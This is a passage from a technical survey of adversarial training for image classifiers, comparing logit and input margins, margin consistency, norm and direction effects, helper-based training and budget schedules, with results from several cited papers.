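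Clean accuracy fell from 88.9% at strength 4 to 84.9% at strength 16. Average test loss still fell slightly, from 0.683 to 0.650, because the additional mistakes were less confident. Training loss rose from 0.014 to 0.105, so the gap between training and test loss shrank. For this reason, Wen and colleagues describe adversarial training as a form of regularisation, a restriction that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely.

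### Did the images move closer to the boundary?

Wen and colleagues conclude that this smoothing "concentrates samples around decision boundaries", but they measured logit margins. An image with a logit margin of zero lies on the boundary, but a small positive margin does not show that the boundary is near. If the logit margin halves, the distance to the boundary stays the same when the slope also halves, and grows when the slope falls by more than half.

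Their attack results allow a rough check. They tested all three networks with ten-step PGD at a budget of 8/255, but counted only the images that each network had classified correctly before the attack. Multiplying each result by that network's clean accuracy converts it into a share of all test images.

| | Strength 4 | Strength 8 | Strength 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.9% | 87.5% | 84.9% |
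| Still correct under attack, among those images | 65.9% | 65.2% | 72.2% |
| Robust accuracy, all test images | 58.6% | 57.1% | 61.3% |
| Correct, but margin within 8/255 | 30.3% | 30.4% | 23.6% |

Although logit margins were closer to zero at strength 16 than at strength 4, a smaller share of images were correct but within 8/255 of the boundary, and robust accuracy was slightly higher. In a deeper, 110-layer network, the same calculation gives robust accuracies that rise from 51.8% to 58.3% and then 61.6%. Some images did end up on the wrong side of the boundary, since the share of misclassified images in the 56-layer network rose from 11.1% to 15.1%.

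This check uses only one budget, so it cannot show how margins changed below 8/255. The attack may also have been weak, since the robust accuracies are well above that of Mądry and colleagues' network. But the more thorough measurements by Ding and colleagues support the same conclusion, since their network trained at 16/255 had a slightly larger average input margin than the one trained at 8/255. The results of Wen and colleagues are therefore good evidence of lower confidence, but not of shorter distances.

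Their theory does not show that a small logit margin implies a small input margin either. It includes an inequality in the opposite direction from the Lipschitz bound. The logit margin must be at least the input margin times a factor that contains the product of the smallest singular values of all layers but the last. If this factor were large, a small logit margin would force the input margin to be small. But if the smallest singular value in each of 55 layers were 0.5, the product would be below $10^{-16}$, and the inequality would barely limit the input margin. The inequality also depends on the assumption that the logit margin falls steadily on the way to the nearest boundary point.

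Wen and colleagues' finding is compatible with that of Zhang and colleagues, who describe adversarial training as a way to enlarge margins, although the two seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues mean logit margins, and their evidence comes from a detector that flags inputs whose logit margins look too small for the estimated slope and the budget. At an l2 budget of 0.5, the detector wrongly flagged 93.6% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images when the network had standard training and 32.2% when it had adversarial training. Larger logits would raise the estimated slope as well as the logit margins, so this drop is better evidence that margins grew relative to the slope than that the network became more confident.

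### When confidence ranks images by distance

Although confidence is a poor guide to distance when comparing networks, it can be a good guide to which images are closer to the boundary of a single network. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a network margin-consistent if, for every pair of inputs,

$$d(x_1)\le d(x_2)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m(x_1)\le m(x_2).$$

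They measure both margins from the class that the network predicts, so a misclassified image also has a positive margin in their study.

Margin consistency is provably necessary and sufficient for using confidence to find vulnerable images. If it holds, then for any perturbation budget, some logit-margin threshold separates the images whose distance to the decision boundary is within the budget from those further away. That threshold is the logit margin of the furthest image still within the budget. If it fails, the logit margin ranks some pair of images in the wrong order by distance, and no threshold works for a budget that falls between their two distances.

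To test real networks, Ngnawé and colleagues used FAB to estimate the input margins of 10,000 test images, then compared the ranking of the images by input margin with their ranking by logit margin. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of image pairs that both rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. Without ties, a value of 0.75 means the rankings agree on 87.5% of pairs.

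The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.82 for 17 of the 19 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, between 0.74 and 0.85 for all 13 CIFAR-100 networks, and between 0.63 and 0.78 for five ImageNet networks tested on 1,000 images. For a network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues, the correlation was 0.75, and a logit threshold that flagged 95% of the images with margins within 8/255 also flagged 23% of the images with larger margins. The ranking is therefore useful but far from perfect. FAB's distances are also only upper bounds on the true margins.

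The two exceptions on CIFAR-10 were networks from Ding and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.28, and Xu and colleagues, with 0.43. For each, a threshold that caught 95% of the vulnerable images also flagged about 83% of the others. Both networks came from methods designed to enlarge input margins directly. Two networks are weak evidence that such methods break the link with confidence, and an l2 network from Ding and colleagues had a correlation of 0.66. Low robustness does not explain the exceptions, since Xu and colleagues' network had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, higher than most of the other networks.

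Even in these two networks, the features (the values that the last layer turns into logits) contained more information about distance than the logit margins did. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict input margins from the features, using 5,000 training images with estimated margins. Its predictions had a correlation with input margins of 0.57 for the first network and 0.62 for the second, compared with 0.28 and 0.43 for the logit margins.

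A Lipschitz bound does not guarantee margin consistency. If the constant is 10, an image at distance 1 may have any logit margin up to 10, and an image at distance 2 may have any up to 20. Margins of 8 and 3 would satisfy the bound but put the images in the wrong order. Margin consistency depends on whether the slope $s$ is similar for different images. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that this happens when the network preserves distances towards the boundary, up to a common scale, as it turns images into features. In the networks they examined, input margins correlated with distances between features, and those distances correlated with logit margins.

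The common scale can differ between networks. Both networks in the example at $x=1$ are perfectly margin-consistent because each has a constant slope, yet comparing their logit margins wrongly identifies which boundary is closer. Even with high rank correlations, therefore, lower confidence as the training budget grows does not show that distances are shorter. High rank correlations do offer some support for training methods that weight images by their logit margins.

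More recent work extends the idea beyond photographs and deliberate attacks. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) applies it to microscope slides of lung tumours. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) studies perturbations such as random noise. Noise can change the predicted class only if it raises another class's logit, relative to the predicted class's logit, by at least the original logit margin. If the noise shifts the logits of all images by similar amounts, the images with the smallest logit margins are the most likely to change class, regardless of their distance to the nearest point on the decision boundary.

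## How the margin depends on direction and norm

An image's margin is its distance to the nearest point on the decision boundary. In most directions from the image, the boundary is farther away than that. Adversarial training can push the boundary back a long way in some of these directions and barely change the margin, because the nearest point lies in a different direction.

### One image, many distances

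Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, define the margin of an image $x$ along a direction $v$ as

$$m(x,v)=\min\{|a|\;:\;x+av\ \text{lies on the decision boundary}\},$$

where $v$ has l2 length 1. The l2 margin of a correctly classified image is the smallest value of $m(x,v)$ over all directions.

If the boundary is flat, the distance in any direction follows from the margin $d$ and the angle $\theta$ between $v$ and the shortest path to the boundary:

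$$m(x,v)=\frac{d}{|\cos\theta|}.$$

In the earlier example of a linear classifier with $w=(3,4)$, the point $(2,1)$ has an l2 margin of 1. The boundary is 1.25 away along the second coordinate and 1.67 away along the first. Moving along $(0.8,-0.6)$, which is parallel to the boundary, never reaches it.

These differences become extreme in 3,072 dimensions, because two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018. An image with an l2 margin of 0.5 from a flat boundary would therefore be roughly 28 away from it in a random direction, which is half the largest possible distance between two CIFAR-10 pictures. So random noise is a poor test of the margin, while an attack that follows the gradient can find the direction in which the boundary is closest.

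### The same margin in another norm

The norm also decides which directions count as short. For inputs with $n$ values, the l-infinity margin $d_\infty$ and the l2 margin $d_2$ of the same image satisfy

$$d_\infty\ \le\ d_2\ \le\ \sqrt{n}\;d_\infty.$$

The first inequality holds because the largest change to a single value cannot exceed the l2 length of the whole perturbation. The second holds because a perturbation that changes every value by at most $d_\infty$ has an l2 length of at most $\sqrt n\,d_\infty$.

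For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, robustness at 8/255 in l-infinity guarantees an l2 margin of only about 0.031, the same as the l-infinity budget. The perturbations within that budget form a cube around the image. At its corners, every value changes by the full 8/255, so the l2 distance from the image is $\sqrt n$ (about 55.4) times the budget, or about 1.74. A point chosen at random inside the cube is typically about 1.0 away. Training against the whole cube therefore covers some l2 perturbations of length 1.74 but leaves out others barely longer than 0.031 that put nearly all the change into one value.

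Conversely, an l2 margin of 0.5, the usual l2 budget, ensures an l-infinity margin of only 0.009, or 2.3/255. Passing one of the two standard CIFAR-10 tests therefore does not guarantee passing the other.

Where an image falls between these limits depends on how evenly the classifier spreads its sensitivity over the input values. For a linear classifier, the margin formula gives

$$\frac{d_2}{d_\infty}=\frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}.$$

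If all 3,072 weights have the same size, the l2 margin is 55.4 times the l-infinity margin. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero, the factor is about 44, and an l-infinity margin of 8/255 corresponds to an l2 margin of about 1.39. But if only 100 weights are nonzero and they are equally large, the factor is 10 and the l2 margin is 0.31. The first two classifiers would pass the usual l2 test at this image and the third would fail it, although all three have the same l-infinity margin.

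Training under one norm can favour a classifier that does badly under another. A worst-case l-infinity attack of size $\varepsilon$ lowers a linear score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, and a worst-case l2 attack lowers it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. Suppose two linear classifiers both give an image a score of 1. One has a single weight of 5, and the other has 100 weights of 0.5. Both have an l2 margin of 0.2, so l2 training favours neither. Their l-infinity margins are 0.2 and 0.02, so l-infinity training strongly favours the first, which depends on only one input value. Deep networks usually fall between these extremes, and robustness gained under one norm tends to carry over only partly to another.

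### Fifty perpendicular directions

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how the distance to the boundary varies with direction. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that all the networks under study classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest l2 perturbation that changed the predicted class, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on until they had 50.

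The optimiser had to keep every colour value within the valid range while it searched. Earlier studies had instead clipped invalid values afterwards, which changes the direction of a perturbation. Paiton and colleagues checked two of these studies on 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of clipped directions was still exactly perpendicular.

They compared a 50-layer residual network with standard training and the same architecture after adversarial training at a budget of 0.5. In their abstract they write that boundary distances "reduce" after adversarial training, but their own measurements show that the distances grow. They report these as accuracies at several perturbation lengths. Dividing each by the network's clean accuracy gives the number of images, out of 100, whose boundary lies beyond that length:

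| l2 length | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

After standard training, every image had a boundary within 0.5 in all of the first ten directions. After adversarial training, 72 images had no boundary that close even in the nearest direction. A wider and deeper network gave similar results, with somewhat larger distances after adversarial training. On MNIST, accuracy under perturbations of length 2 along the first direction was 1.8% after standard training and 69% after adversarial training.

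For 28 images, the adversarially trained network still had a decision boundary within the training budget of 0.5 along the first direction. Only seven images had a boundary that close along the second direction, so for at least 21 of the 28, the second distance exceeded the budget. For at least nine of the 28, the tenth distance was more than twice the budget. An image can therefore be close to a boundary in one direction and much farther from it in others. However, the search may have missed shorter perturbations, so the measured distances, especially the later ones, could be too large.

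An l2 margin must exceed 1.74 to guarantee an l-infinity margin above 8/255. The table shows that at most 40 of the 100 images had an l2 margin that large. For the rest, the l2 margin doesn't determine whether the image is robust to l-infinity perturbations of size 8/255.

A perturbation's length is also an imperfect guide to how much it changes what people see. In Paiton and colleagues' examples, a ship could pass for a car at first glance after a perturbation of length 1.12, but a horse was still clearly a horse after one of length 1.2.

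### Flatter boundaries and more neighbours

A single flat boundary could account for only one of the 50 perpendicular directions, because once the first perturbation points straight at the boundary, every direction perpendicular to it runs parallel to the boundary and never meets it. With ten classes, an image has at most nine boundaries with other classes, so flat boundaries could account for at most nine of the directions, and the rest exist because the boundaries curve.

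The curvature of the decision boundary affects in how many directions the boundary is close to an image. If the nearest point of a flat boundary is 1 away, the boundary is 2 away in a direction 60 degrees from the shortest path. If the boundary is a sphere of radius 1 centred on the image, it is 1 away in every direction. Flattening a boundary that curves around an image therefore increases the distance to it in other directions without changing the margin.

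Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary for 50 of the images, at points found by moving in ten directions from each image. At each point they calculated the principal curvatures, the rates at which the boundary bends along a set of perpendicular directions. This calculation needs a smooth network, so they used a smooth activation function, which hardly affected accuracy. The boundaries were flatter after adversarial training, with a large difference in the directions that attacks had found and a smaller one in random directions. Results for the larger network were similar but came from only ten images, with eight directions each.

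Paiton and colleagues also sampled 100 random directions within the space that the perpendicular perturbations span. The distance to the boundary usually grew smoothly between one perturbation and the next, which is evidence against adversarial examples being isolated points or sitting behind narrow spikes in the boundary. Distances varied less between these perturbations in the adversarially trained network. They left out boundary points outside the valid colour range, so the longest distances may be missing. At least 40% of the sampled directions remained for the standard network and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one.

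Adversarial training also changed which classes lay nearby. Across the 50 perpendicular directions, the mix of wrong answers became more even for eight of the ten classes, all except birds and ships. In the larger network, this happened for only six. With ten images per class, this is weak evidence of a general pattern. If the pattern holds, it makes large margins harder to achieve, because training has to move more boundaries when an image has more wrong classes nearby.

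### Low and high frequencies

The perpendicular directions that an attack finds differ from image to image. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) instead used directions that have the same meaning for every image. They took these directions from the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns are broad changes in brightness or colour, and high-frequency patterns are fine detail. For each of several frequency bands, they measured the l2 length of the shortest perturbation made only of patterns in that band that changed the network's answer.

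On MNIST and ImageNet, networks with standard training had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the margins were more even. Adversarial training under the l2 norm greatly increased margins on all three datasets, most of all at high frequencies, where the boundary had already been farthest away on MNIST and ImageNet.

The measurements came from a version of DeepFool restricted to each band, so the distances are upper bounds. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also let the perturbed colour values leave the valid range, because they only wanted to locate the boundary. Some of the long distances may therefore end at points that are not valid images, which an attacker could not use.

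Weak attacks are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the pattern changed when the data did. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every picture and trained new networks, the small margins on MNIST and ImageNet largely moved to the high frequencies. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures with the high frequencies removed. It had very large margins at those frequencies, yet its accuracy on ordinary test pictures was only about three percentage points lower than that of the network trained on unfiltered pictures. The latter network's accuracy on the filtered pictures was 27.45%, so it had been relying on fine detail.

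They conclude that networks place boundaries along directions that help distinguish the classes, and that their outputs barely change along the others. In a synthetic dataset with 100 dimensions, one direction determined the label and the other 99 contained only noise. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction and 102 within three random directions perpendicular to it.

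Adversarial training enlarged the high-frequency margins most, even though the perturbations it used on CIFAR-10 were concentrated in the low frequencies. A second synthetic dataset suggests how this can happen. Its classes formed alternating stripes, widely spaced along one direction, with a small gap between the classes along a perpendicular direction. When the parameter that set the gap was below 0.2, the network used the stripes and barely used the gap. Above 0.5, the network switched abruptly to the gap and stopped using the stripes. A small shift of the training points in one direction had therefore removed the boundaries along the other.

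Moving a few points can have a similar effect on a real network. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network with 90% accuracy, replaced 100 of its training images with correctly labeled adversarial versions, and continued training. Accuracy stayed at 90%, but the distance to the boundary in the original adversarial direction increased greatly around those 100 images, though not around 1,000 unmodified images. The increase was far larger than the perturbations that caused it. Adversarial training makes a similar replacement at every step.

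### Margins larger than robustness needs

In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) examined how the decision boundary changes during adversarial training and found an "unwarranted increase in the margin along certain adversarial directions", which they blame for the loss of clean accuracy.

The measurement uses $m(x,v)$, the margin of an image $x$ along a direction $v$. Liang and colleagues define the adversarial direction of an image as the perturbation that PGD finds, divided by its length. The distance to the boundary along that direction can then be compared with the budget. If the budget is 8/255 and the boundary lies at 100/255, the excess is 92/255, and the network gives the original label to every point in between along that direction.

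This reduces accuracy only if images of another class lie in the additional space. The closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 54/255 apart in l-infinity, so a boundary 20/255 or even 40/255 from a training image, measured along a straight line, could not lie beyond a training image of another class. The excess would have to be considerably larger to misclassify known images this way. The very long distances Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found make this plausible, though an image of another class would still have to lie in the right direction.

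Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds another example for each training image. It doubles the adversarial perturbation and labels the result using a separate network with standard training, whose boundary is closer to the image. This label is deliberately wrong for the original image. Training then pushes the network to keep its prediction at the end of the ordinary perturbation but change it by twice that distance. With a perturbation of 8/255, the boundary should therefore fall between 8/255 and 16/255 along that direction. The helper examples account for only part of the loss, so they pull the boundary towards this range but don't guarantee that it falls there.

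Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report notably higher clean accuracy without a loss of robustness, and a better trade-off between the two than existing defences. Their code release, *Helper-based Adversarial Training*, lists these results for 18-layer residual networks trained without additional data. The last column is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

| Data and l-infinity budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct, margin within the budget |
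|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 84.90% | 49.08% | 35.82% |
| CIFAR-10, 12/255 | 79.30% | 33.47% | 45.83% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 93.08% | 52.83% | 40.25% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 8/255 | 52.60% | 18.14% | 34.46% |

With additional unlabelled photographs, a larger CIFAR-10 network reached 91.30% clean and 62.50% robust accuracy. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli note that robustness in this setting was about 0.3 to 0.5 points below that of the earlier method whose improvements they adopted. They attribute the gap to an unreleased dataset.

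A gain in clean accuracy would support their explanation but not establish it. The helper labels come from a network with standard training, which is more accurate on unperturbed images, so some of the gain could come from the class information in its labels. To show that the excess margin is responsible, an experiment would have to shorten the same distances without a second network's labels.

Liang and colleagues accept the excessive-margin explanation and attribute the excess to using one budget for all examples, so they fit a budget to each example instead. When they trained CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks at a range of budgets, robust accuracy rose by less and less as the budget grew, while clean accuracy kept falling. Excessive margins would produce this pattern, but so would a shift in the best possible boundary as the budget grows.

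### Long distances beside a short one

A classifier can have excessive margins in some directions and still have a small margin overall. Suppose that standard training leaves a flat boundary 0.1 from an image in the adversarial direction $r$. Adversarial training then turns the boundary, so that its nearest point is 0.6 away in a direction 85 degrees from $r$. The distance along $r$ is now $0.6/\cos 85^\circ$, or about 6.9. The margin has grown sixfold, while the distance along $r$ has grown almost seventyfold. Measurements along $r$ alone would suggest that the boundary had moved much too far, even though a new attack would cross it at a distance of 0.6.

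The frequency measurements have a similar explanation. Divide the input space into perpendicular groups of directions, such as low and high frequencies, and let $d_j$ be the shortest distance to a flat boundary using only directions in group $j$. For a linear classifier, $d_j$ is the score divided by the length of the part of $w$ in that group. The squared lengths of these parts add up to the squared length of $w$, so

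$$\frac{1}{d^2}=\sum_j\frac{1}{d_j^2}.$$

If the low-frequency and high-frequency distances are both 1, the overall l2 margin is 0.71. Raising the high-frequency distance to 10 increases the margin to 0.995, and raising it to 100 increases it to 0.99995. The margin cannot exceed the low-frequency distance of 1, however large the high-frequency distance is. Deep networks do not follow this formula exactly, but their margin cannot exceed the shortest distance in any group either.

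The 18-layer CIFAR-10 network in the table was trained with helper examples to limit its longest distances to the boundary, but it classified more than a third of the test images correctly with margins of 8/255 or less. Helper examples correct the boundary where it has moved too far from an image, but to enlarge the smallest margins, training has to move the boundary away from the image in the direction where it is closest.

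## How a training step at a fixed budget changes margins

A step of adversarial training lowers the loss at attacked versions of the images in a batch. An attacked image usually lies either short of the decision boundary or beyond it, so a lower loss there does not guarantee that the boundary has moved away from the original image. The same weights classify every image, so an update that increases one image's margin may reduce another's.

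### Margins over a training run

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked margins during training on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. After every epoch (one pass through the training set), they used DeepFool to estimate the margins of 1,000 randomly chosen images. Before training, the boundary lay very close to the images, and the average margin jumped during the first epoch. With standard training, it then fell for the rest of the run, even after the error rate had almost stopped changing. With adversarial training, in which PGD images replaced half of each batch, the average stayed much closer to its early level. It fell slightly on Fashion-MNIST and rose slightly on MNIST, where the l2 average was nearly twice as large as with standard training.

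Overfitting does not explain well why margins shrank under standard training, because they shrank while test error was still falling and were about the same on training and test images. Mickisch and colleagues also reject the idea that the networks were too small to combine accuracy with large margins, since the same architectures kept larger margins under adversarial training. That argument is weaker, because a network too small for both could still keep large margins with somewhat lower accuracy.

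Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, found the same fall in a linear classifier, where the margins are exact. They used standard training to teach it to tell zeros from ones in MNIST. The average margin fell throughout the run, while the smallest margin rose towards the largest value any linear classifier can achieve. Both trends continued after the classifier stopped making errors on the training images.

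The average margin and the smallest margin can move in opposite directions. Suppose one class has nine examples at $(4,0)$ and one at $(0,1)$, the other class is its mirror image through the origin, and the boundary is a line through the origin. A vertical boundary gives nine examples in each class a margin of 4 and the tenth a margin of 0, for an average of 3.6. The boundary that maximizes the smallest margin has normal vector $w=(1,4)$ and gives every example a margin of 0.97. Turning the boundary from the first position to the second raises the tenth example's margin from 0 to 0.97 but reduces the other nine margins by about three quarters.

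Wu and Yu saw the same pattern in deeper networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, although they could only estimate the margins of those networks. They did not track margins during adversarial training, so the evidence that adversarial training keeps the average margin steady comes from the two easy datasets that Mickisch and colleagues used.

The averages in both studies count a misclassified image by its distance to the boundary instead of as zero. Mickisch and colleagues also looked at these images separately and found that the boundary moved towards them under both kinds of training. The boundary has to pass over an image for it to become correctly classified. Just afterwards it is still very close to the image, so correcting errors keeps producing small positive margins that later steps have to enlarge.

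### What a lower worst-case loss guarantees

Ding and colleagues proved a theorem about when such a step enlarges a margin. It concerns a single image $x$ of class $y$ and uses the negative logit margin as the loss:

$$\ell(\delta)=\max_{j\ne y}f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta).$$

This loss is negative where the network classifies correctly and zero on the decision boundary. Let $\rho$ be the highest loss before the step over all perturbations within the budget $\varepsilon$, and let $D(\rho)$ be the length of the shortest perturbation with a loss of at least $\rho$. By the theorem, if the step brings the highest loss within the budget below $\rho$, then $D(\rho)$ does not shrink.

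The proof is short. Before the step, some perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ or less has a loss of $\rho$, so $D(\rho)\le\varepsilon$. After the step, no perturbation that short has a loss of $\rho$, so $D(\rho)>\varepsilon$. What this means for the margin $d$, which is $D(0)$, depends on how the budget compares with it:

- **If the budget equals the margin,** the worst perturbation ends exactly on the boundary and $\rho=0$. Then $D(\rho)$ is the margin itself, and the step enlarges it.
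- **If the budget is smaller than the margin,** the attack stops short of the boundary and $\rho$ is at most zero. Moving outward from the image, the loss reaches $\rho$ no later than it reaches zero, so $D(\rho)$ is a lower bound on the margin. The step raises this lower bound.
- **If the budget is larger than the margin,** the attack can cross the boundary and $\rho$ is at least zero. Now $D(\rho)$ is an upper bound on the margin. The step raises the upper bound, which leaves the margin free to shrink.

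As a simple example, suppose only perturbations in one direction matter and the loss at distance $t$ from the image is $t-1$, so the margin is 1. The table shows three possible training steps.

| Budget | Loss after the step | Worst loss within the budget | $D(\rho)$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $t-1.25$ | 1 → 0.75 | 2 → 2.25 | 1 → 1.25 |
| 2 | $0.5t-0.25$ | 1 → 0.75 | 2 → 2.5 | 1 → 0.5 |
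| 0.5 | $2t-1.6$ | −0.5 → −0.6 | 0.5 → 0.55 | 1 → 0.8 |

At a budget of 2, the first two steps lower the worst loss by the same amount, but one enlarges the margin by a quarter and the other halves it. The step that halves the margin also raises the upper bound further. It flattens the loss, which lowers it at distance 2 but raises it close to the image, where the logit margin drops from 1 to 0.25. At a budget of 0.5, the loss near the image falls, but the slope doubles and the boundary moves closer.

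If the budget were 1, equal to the margin, neither harmful step would count as a success, because the two steps would raise the loss at distance 1 from zero to 0.25 and 0.4, respectively.

The second and third cases differ in how far a successful step can reduce the margin. When the margin is larger than the budget, it can shrink but stays above the budget, because the new lower bound is above $\varepsilon$. An image that is already robust therefore stays robust. When the margin is smaller than the budget, it can fall by any amount, unless the step brings the worst loss below zero, which makes the image robust at once. Most steps are too small to do that, so the theorem guarantees the least for the images that adversarial training most needs to improve.

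Adversarial training normally uses cross-entropy instead of the logit margin loss above. For a single image, cross-entropy rises and falls with a smoothed version of that loss. The smoothed loss is zero where the network gives the correct class a probability of exactly one half, so the theorem still holds if we replace the decision boundary with this one-half boundary. The two boundaries are the same when there are two classes, but with ten, a network can classify an image correctly while giving the correct class a probability of only 30%, so the one-half boundary can be closer to the image than the decision boundary. Ding and colleagues conclude that training with cross-entropy approximately maximises a lower bound on the margin as long as the budget is no larger than the distance to the one-half boundary.

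### Images with margins near zero

To test the theorem, Ding and colleagues measured the l2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images after each epoch, using 1,000 steps of DDN. They compared PGD training at a budget of 2.5, which is large for this dataset, with their own method, MMA, which uses each image's current margin as its budget. Nearly all the margins were close to zero at the start, and both methods enlarged them on average. With PGD training, however, some stayed near zero throughout, while others grew beyond 2.5. Ding and colleagues write that PGD training "gives up" on the hard images. At the end, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05 after PGD training, compared with 20.4% after MMA.

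Most of the images near zero were probably misclassified, which makes their margin zero by definition. The appendix reports that the PGD network misclassified 34.8% of test images and the MMA network 17.9%. These figures are close to the shares of images near zero, 37.8% and 20.4%, although the error on training images is usually somewhat lower. Among test images, the PGD network also had fewer correctly classified images with margins of 0.5 or less, 9.6% against 17.9% for MMA. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a large fixed budget leaves many images misclassified, but poor evidence that it leaves many correctly classified images very close to the boundary.

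The same appendix covers networks trained at five l2 budgets. The first three columns of results below come from attacks on all the test images. The last column comes from a minimum-norm attack on the first 1,000 and gives the margin that a quarter of those images exceed.

| Training budget | Misclassified | Correct, margin up to 0.5 | Margin above 0.5 | Upper quartile of margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
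| 0.5 | 10.9% | 23.5% | 65.6% | 1.21 |
| 1.0 | 16.8% | 16.6% | 66.7% | 1.62 |
| 1.5 | 24.2% | 13.1% | 62.7% | 1.87 |
| 2.0 | 29.0% | 11.3% | 59.8% | 2.03 |
| 2.5 | 34.8% | 9.6% | 55.6% | 2.10 |

As the training budget grows, the network makes more errors, fewer images have small positive margins, and the largest margins grow. The average margin still rises, from 0.80 to 1.19. These results are consistent with the theorem, whose guarantee covers only images that are already robust. They don't prove that the training steps went wrong, because at a large budget even the best possible boundary may have to sacrifice some images to make the rest robust.

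### Growing the budget gradually

Margins are close to zero when training starts, so any useful budget is larger than almost all of them. Ding and colleagues reasoned that if the budget started at zero and grew, more of the early training would fall under the favourable cases of the theorem. They tried this on CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity norm, raising the budget linearly over 50 epochs and then keeping it fixed. The table compares these networks with ones trained at the full budget from the start.

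| Final budget | Schedule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at the final budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Fixed | 85.14% | 46.47% | 46.47% |
| 8/255 | Growing | 85.63% | 46.19% | 46.19% |
| 16/255 | Fixed | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| 16/255 | Growing | 70.68% | 47.00% | 21.72% |
| 20/255 | Fixed | 61.06% | 43.13% | 15.66% |
| 20/255 | Growing | 65.81% | 44.39% | 13.80% |
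| 24/255 | Fixed | 10.90% | 10.34% | 9.69% |
| 24/255 | Growing | 58.36% | 41.13% | 9.66% |

Training with a fixed budget and training with a growing budget differ little up to 20/255. At 24/255, training with a fixed budget gives only about 10% accuracy, which a network can reach by giving the same answer for every image. Growing the budget brings clean accuracy back up to 58.36%.

At its training budget of 24/255, though, the network trained with the gradual schedule is no more robust than the collapsed one. Both are robust on about 9.7% of test images. A network that always gives the same answer is right on 10% of the images, and no perturbation can change that. The gradual schedule preserves clean accuracy and margins smaller than 24/255, but an error count at 24/255 measures neither.

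On MNIST, growing the budget during training also succeeds by the standard used in training. With a fixed l-infinity budget of 0.45, accuracy was 11.35%, the share of ones among the test digits, so the network had presumably learned to answer "one" every time. With a growing budget, clean accuracy was 98.89% and robust accuracy at 0.4 was 87.28%. Training at the full budget from the start therefore failed to find a far better solution that existed.

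The theorem predicts that large budgets are risky, but not the budget at which collapse begins. Fixed-budget training works well at 8/255, even though that budget is also larger than nearly every margin early in training. The gradual schedule does not keep the budget below the margins for long either. The network that reached 24/255 did not collapse, although by the end its margins were no larger than its budget on more than 90% of test images.

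A network that gives all ten classes the same probability has a cross-entropy loss of $\log 10$, or about 2.3, under any attack. If an attack can overturn everything a new network has begun to learn, the loss rises above 2.3, and training may then push the network towards ignoring its input. Starting with weak attacks may give the network time to learn something that stronger attacks can't overturn.

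### How fast the boundary moves

The theorem assumes that the step lowers the worst-case loss on a given image. A real training step lowers the average loss over a batch, so the loss on some images may rise. Xu and colleagues derived a formula for how a step changes each image's margin, regardless of what produced the step.

Let $g(x,\theta)$ be the logit margin at input $x$ with weights $\theta$, and let $\hat x$ be the boundary point nearest to the image. If the weights change continuously over time, $\hat x$ moves with the boundary, and the logit margin there stays at zero. Its rate of change is therefore zero as well:

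$$\nabla_x g\cdot\frac{d\hat x}{dt}+\nabla_\theta g\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt}=0.$$

Under the l2 norm, the shortest path from the image meets the boundary at a right angle. The gradient $\nabla_x g$ at $\hat x$ therefore points straight back at the image, and the distance between them grows at the rate

$$\frac{dd}{dt}=-\frac{\nabla_x g}{\|\nabla_x g\|_2}\cdot\frac{d\hat x}{dt}.$$

Combining the two equations removes the movement of $\hat x$, which would be hard to compute. Xu and colleagues prove the result for all the usual norms, with the dual norm in the denominator:

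$$\frac{dd}{dt}=\frac{\nabla_\theta g(\hat x,\theta)\cdot\dfrac{d\theta}{dt}}{\|\nabla_x g(\hat x,\theta)\|_q}.$$

This ratio is the speed of the decision boundary relative to the image. The numerator is the rate at which the logit margin rises at the old boundary point, and the denominator is its slope there. When the slope is steeper, the same change in the logits moves the boundary less. The same formula holds for the l-infinity norm with $q=1$, but it needs a separate proof because that norm is not differentiable at its corners.

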